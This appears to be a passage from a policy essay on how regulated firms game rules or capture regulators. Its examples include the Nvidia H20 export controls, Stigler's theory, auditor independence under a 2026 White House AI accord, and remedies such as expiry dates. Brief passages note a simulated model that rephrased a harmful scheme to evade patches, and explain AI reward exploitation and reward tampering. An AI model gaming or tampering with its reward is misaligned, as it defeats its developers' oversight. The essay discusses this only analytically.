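Frequent changes are expensive for companies that have to comply. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the April 2025 decision, mostly for H20 chips and parts it could no longer sell (Nvidia, 2025). Three months later, the government reversed the decision. Nvidia can absorb such a loss, but a smaller company might avoid the market. Some complained that only a few specialists could fully understand even the October 2022 rule, and that other firms would give up legitimate sales to be safe.

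Advance warning makes changes easier to bear, but it also gives people time to defeat them. The Bureau rejected calls for longer notice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by publishing the conditions under which a rule will change, then changing it quickly once they are met. Firms can then plan for a revision without knowing its date. This works less well if a firm can influence the conditions or see that they are about to be met.

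The agency also needs enough staff to keep up. The January 2026 policy was expected to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year, but for each one officials may have to judge whether American customers will face delays, whether a factory has spare capacity and who will use the chips remotely. Revising the rules every year also leaves the agency less time to check compliance with the current ones.

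There is also little evidence that revising a rule quickly is enough. In He's simulation, updating a clear rule after harm reduced the harm only slightly, and the SocioHack model often responded to a new patch by describing the same scheme in different words. Kane's regulatory cycle would lead us to expect the same. The chip controls are probably the best real-world test, because the Bureau was free to act quickly, dealt with only a few companies and revised its rules repeatedly. Yet its 2024 updates left the H20 on sale because none of them limited what made the chip useful.

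A regulator can still close a known loophole at once with a narrow patch that expires in a year, and use that year to prepare a better rule by finding out why the loophole was profitable and which substitutes firms would turn to next. For the A800, the patch would have been a lower cap on connection speed. The regulator would then have studied what else makes a chip useful for AI, and memory bandwidth would have been an obvious candidate before anyone had designed the H20.

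## Keeping the regulated party from shaping the rule

Closing loopholes makes a rule harder to game, which can give regulated parties more reason to try to change the rule instead. For example, after the United States closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued publicly against the controls and met President Trump in July 2025. Within days, the government told Nvidia that sales could resume.

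Regulatory capture, or shaping a rule for one's own benefit, can defeat the rule's purpose as thoroughly as gaming does, but it is harder to prove. Whether the H20 decision was an example depends on why officials made it.

### The cheapest way to meet a limit

A firm facing a limit can change its conduct, game the measurement or get the rule changed. If it cares only about cost, it will choose the cheapest option. Suppose a factory has to lower its emissions reading by 10 units to meet a limit. Cutting emissions costs 5 per unit, gaming the measurement costs 2 per unit, and lobbying for a higher limit costs 30 in total.

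| Situation | Real change | Gaming | Lobbying | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 50 | 20 | 30 | Gaming |
| Audits raise the cost of gaming to 6 a unit | 50 | 60 | 30 | Lobbying |
| Same audits, but lobbying costs 55 | 50 | 60 | 55 | Real change |

The audits stop the gaming, but the factory still pollutes as much as before. It cuts its pollution only when lobbying costs more than 50.

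Lobbying costs the same however far the factory is from the limit. With audits, a factory that needed to cut only 5 units would pay 25 for real cuts rather than lobby. For cuts of more than 6 units, lobbying is cheaper, so stricter limits lead to more lobbying. Ten such factories could also split the cost of lobbying and pay 3 each, which is less than gaming would cost them even without audits, though each would prefer the others to pay.

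Lobbying may also fail, in which case the factory has spent 30 and must still make the real cuts. If the chance of success is *q*, lobbying saves 50*q* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 60 per cent. A regulator can therefore deter lobbying by making it less likely to succeed, as well as more expensive.

*The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2012) treats lobbying and avoidance as parts of the regulatory cycle that Kane had described since the 1980s. He compares banks to children, who obey a rule, defy it or look for a loophole depending on what they would lose by each choice. Banks can lobby their regulators as children lobby their parents, but they can also help elect new officials.

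An AI model in training has less influence over its reward than a child has over a parent's rules. It can exploit a flawed reward, but it normally can't persuade its developer to adopt a different one. The closest equivalent to such persuasion is reward tampering, where a system alters the reward itself. Models would be more like firms in this respect if developers let them help write the rewards for later models.

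Capture is also harder than gaming for an inspector to detect. When a factory games a measurement, an inspector can compare the reading with the factory's real emissions. But a factory that has had the limit raised complies honestly, so an inspector who checks it against the rule will find nothing wrong.

Lobbying is also lawful, and it can improve a rule. Exporters had good reason to complain about the catch-all in the 2022 chip controls, and the government then replaced it. The banks' lawsuit over stress tests served their own interests, but it raised a fair objection to secret requirements.

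Officials also have their own aims. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the H20 decision to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia may have persuaded the government, or it may have asked for something the government already had reason to give.

### Stigler's theory

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is normally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He regarded rules that burden the industry as exceptions. The usual view in the 1960s had been that governments regulate industries to protect the public, though sometimes badly.

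His argument starts with what a government can do for an industry: pay it a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or enforce fixed prices. Firms often prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

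Stigler then asked why voters put up with this. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Learning about the quotas and campaigning against them would cost any one person more than that, and an election lets voters express only a general preference across hundreds of issues. An oil refiner had enough at stake to justify spending a great deal of money and effort on the same policy.

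A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gains ten determined opponents and little gratitude from the public. An industry can also supply the votes and money that political parties need and get favourable regulation in return, even when the public loses more than the industry gains.

Some of Stigler's evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s, American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited how large and heavy trucks could be. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler found higher weight limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over longer distances and had less to fear from trucks, and where roads were better. The last result could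 also be explained by states trying to protect their roads.

Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbering. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licences earlier. All the statistically significant results agreed with this, but more than half of the estimates were not significant, and Stigler called the results "not robust".

According to a critique in ProMarket, a publication of the research centre named after Stigler, his empirical work was crude and events soon made his theory outdated. Congress freed airline fares and routes in 1978 and loosened the controls on trucking in 1980, although most established carriers had opposed both changes. Stigler explains well why a small group with much to gain has an advantage, but he doesn't explain when such a group will lose.

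### Relying on the industry for facts

In Stigler's account, politicians knowingly trade favours, but an honest regulator can reach the same result when the industry alone knows the facts. Suppose a safety device would bring benefits worth $100 million and cost firms $60 million. If the firms say it will cost $120 million and nobody else can check, a regulator who wants only to serve the public will drop the idea.

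Before the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in the 1990s, some industry forecasts put the price as high as $1,500 a ton. In the first few years, permits mostly sold for less than $200. Falling rail freight rates had made low-sulphur coal unexpectedly cheap, so the forecasters may have been honest. A regulator who finds that an industry's estimate was far too high still can't tell whether the industry misled her.

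Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's model of this problem. In very complex industries, regulators who are trying to serve the public can still make decisions that favour the industry, because they need information that only firms have. McCarty adds that such regulation may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

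The AI industry is likely to influence its own regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of AI experts in the US government, which can't match the industry's pay. Academic research is not fully independent of the industry either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by 17 researchers calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of them had business affiliations that the article did not disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but *Pitfalls* warns that industries have often used such calls to delay regulation until long after the public needed it.

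Firms may also overwhelm an agency with technical material that only they can afford to produce, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments about AI that people and organisations sent to US agencies. They found instead that, in comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

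Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did, so businesses may leave the detailed arguments to their associations. Citations also don't measure influence, and the study doesn't cover private meetings. Tran and colleagues conclude only that the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture has little support.

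### Policy drift

An industry can benefit when circumstances change a rule's effect and nobody updates the rule. Political scientists call this policy drift, a term Jacob Hacker popularised in 2004. The US federal minimum wage, for instance, has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has removed about a third of its value. Employers who prefer a low minimum wage don't need Congress to cut it if they can stop Congress from raising it.

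Blocking a change is usually easier than making one, because opponents need to win at only one stage. Suppose a bill has to pass a committee, the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, and has a 70 per cent chance at each stage. If the stages are independent, it becomes law only 24 per cent of the time. Firms can therefore also lengthen regulatory lag by blocking changes to the rules.

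A loophole can become harder to close as more people use it. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Kane describes a network called CDARS that divided large deposits among its member banks, so one customer could insure up to $50 million. He objected that the network collected the fees while the public insurer bore the extra risk. By 2012 more than 3,000 institutions belonged to it, and Kane argued that such widespread use gives a scheme something like squatter's rights. In 2018 Congress loosened the restrictions on deposits of this kind.

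Firms may defend a strict rule too, once they have paid to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile companies stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust after they met it. He presumed they liked the rule because any new competitor would have to buy the same equipment. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that he needed more evidence, because the rule might have lasted for other reasons, such as public support or the difficulty of changing American law.

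### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss argue that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. In a letter from 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which he expected to increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted, but scholars have often quoted it to show that the railways controlled the commission.

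To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss would require three things:

- an account of the public interest that other people could challenge and show to be mistaken;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The evidence for some famous cases of industry influence is weak. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and historians later attributed the decision to hidden influence by existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected reception.

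Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture by asking whether the public would be better off without the rule. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 40. If industry influence removes 25 of the benefits, the public still gains 35, so the capture is weak and the rule is worth keeping and repairing. If it removes 70, the public loses 10, so the capture is strong and the government should abolish the rule or start again. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and add that deregulation sometimes results from capture too, because firms today seek weaker rules more often than they seek the barriers to competition that Stigler described.

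Their test probably misses some real cases, as they acknowledge, because industries rarely leave a record of their private efforts. The test is a suitable standard for accusing an agency or abolishing a rule, but a regulator needs much less proof to take a simple precaution, such as publishing a list of her meetings.

### Industry influence on AI rules

There is plenty of evidence that AI companies try to influence policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite a count in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

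Wei and colleagues also interviewed policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described companies influencing which issues policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academics in ten. Most experts worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules designed to keep out competitors, but most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the sample probably didn't lean towards the industry.

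In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted possible methods of capture into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common categories were trying to shape public debate and avoiding existing law or interpreting it in disputed ways. The study is useful for identifying tactics, but the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. A count from news stories also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

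Campaign spending has grown as well. Birhane and colleagues report pledges of tens of millions of dollars to a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies don't all want the same rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such spending could also serve a company's interests, since a developer that already meets a strict standard may gain if its rivals have to meet it too.

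The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to prove that industry influence shaped a rule. There is good evidence that the industry tried to capture the Act, but only weak evidence that it succeeded. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral had pressed for lighter rules, and one of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. But the three governments also wanted successful AI companies of their own, and the final Act kept binding duties.

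Groups other than AI developers could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. These groups might press a central regulator to restrict AI in order to protect their own business.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with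 AI companies instead of regulating them.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies and the president's AI task force agreed at a meeting in December that each company would hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine.

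An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor who reports a serious failure has a 50 per cent chance of losing a $10 million contract, an expected loss of $5 million. If the auditor hides the failure, there is a 10 per cent chance of discovery, which would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business and penalties. The expected loss from hiding it is therefore only $2 million. If random re-checks raised the chance of discovery to 30 per cent, that loss would rise to $6 million, more than the expected loss from reporting the failure. As an example of what can happen without such checks, Kane describes how large banks persuaded credit-rating firms before the 2008 crisis to overrate packages of loans, which let the banks hold less capital.

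The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the usual system, many readings clustered just below the legal limit, though the true levels were often above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show which mattered most.

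AI companies could copy parts of this arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Re-checking the auditors' work would be much harder than repeating a pollution reading, because few people outside the companies can judge the safety of an advanced model.

Two firms that sell audits have asked for rules on auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of such rules a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The Gujarat results support both arguments. But Schellman already provides accredited AI audits, so requiring accreditation would also keep out some of its competitors, much like the occupational licences that Stigler studied.

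A government body could check the auditors' work, but it would need to be independent of politicians as well as companies. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes concerns about the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, after the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

The accord's weakness does not by itself show capture. The companies avoided binding rules, but the administration already preferred not to impose them. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that the companies' efforts made the accord weaker than it would otherwise have been.

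### Safeguards and how well they work

American agencies must consult the public on proposed rules, which makes secret bargains harder and gives weaker groups a chance to object. But research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, found that businesses and other well-funded commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

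Governments can also divide power between agencies, so that an industry has to win over more than one. State and federal supervisors take turns examining American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, which makes it possible to compare how strictly they treat the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, found that federal supervisors downgraded these banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. A second agency can catch what a lenient one lets through. But McCarty's model suggests that dividing power could backfire in a very complex industry. Five agencies with two AI experts each may depend more on companies than one agency with ten would.

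The evidence for banning officials from taking jobs in the industry they regulate is not clear-cut, though many people support a ban. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms that defend clients against it had, on the whole, pursued their cases at least as hard as their colleagues. Building a reputation for toughness may be the best way to get such a job. A long ban on industry work could also make it harder for an agency to recruit the AI experts it lacks. A shorter ban on lobbying former colleagues addresses the clearest conflict of interest with less effect on recruitment.

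Publicity helps when the public can see the harm. Moss and Carpenter describe how Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up toxic waste, after newspapers reported on the contamination at Love Canal in New York. The chemical industry had fiercely opposed the programme. Mine inspectors also became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. But action prompted by a disaster comes too late to prevent it, and the press rarely covers a technical definition that has slowly gone out of date.

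Moss and Carpenter's book also recommends that agencies develop their own experts, whose careers don't depend on the industry. It notes that American health agencies with strong scientific staffs have stayed more independent than the bureau that oversees gun dealers. The comparison is suggestive, but gun dealers and drug companies differ in many other ways. Regulators with the expertise to test an AI model themselves don't have to rely on the company's claims about what it can do. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for AI research.

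Courts can strike down a rule that lacks a sound basis, but only after the agency has made it and somebody with legal standing has sued. They are less useful when a rule has become outdated, because there may be no new decision to challenge. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that the White House office that reviews major regulations should also review agencies' failure to act. That would at least require somebody to explain why an outdated rule is still in force.

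Expiry dates are a stronger remedy for drift, but they let an industry get rid of a rule that protects the public just by blocking its renewal. A legislature can avoid much of this danger by putting expiry dates on exemptions and leaving the main duties permanent. For example, if Congress exempted small AI developers from an audit requirement for three years, the audits would begin when the exemption expired unless the developers convinced Congress that they still needed it.
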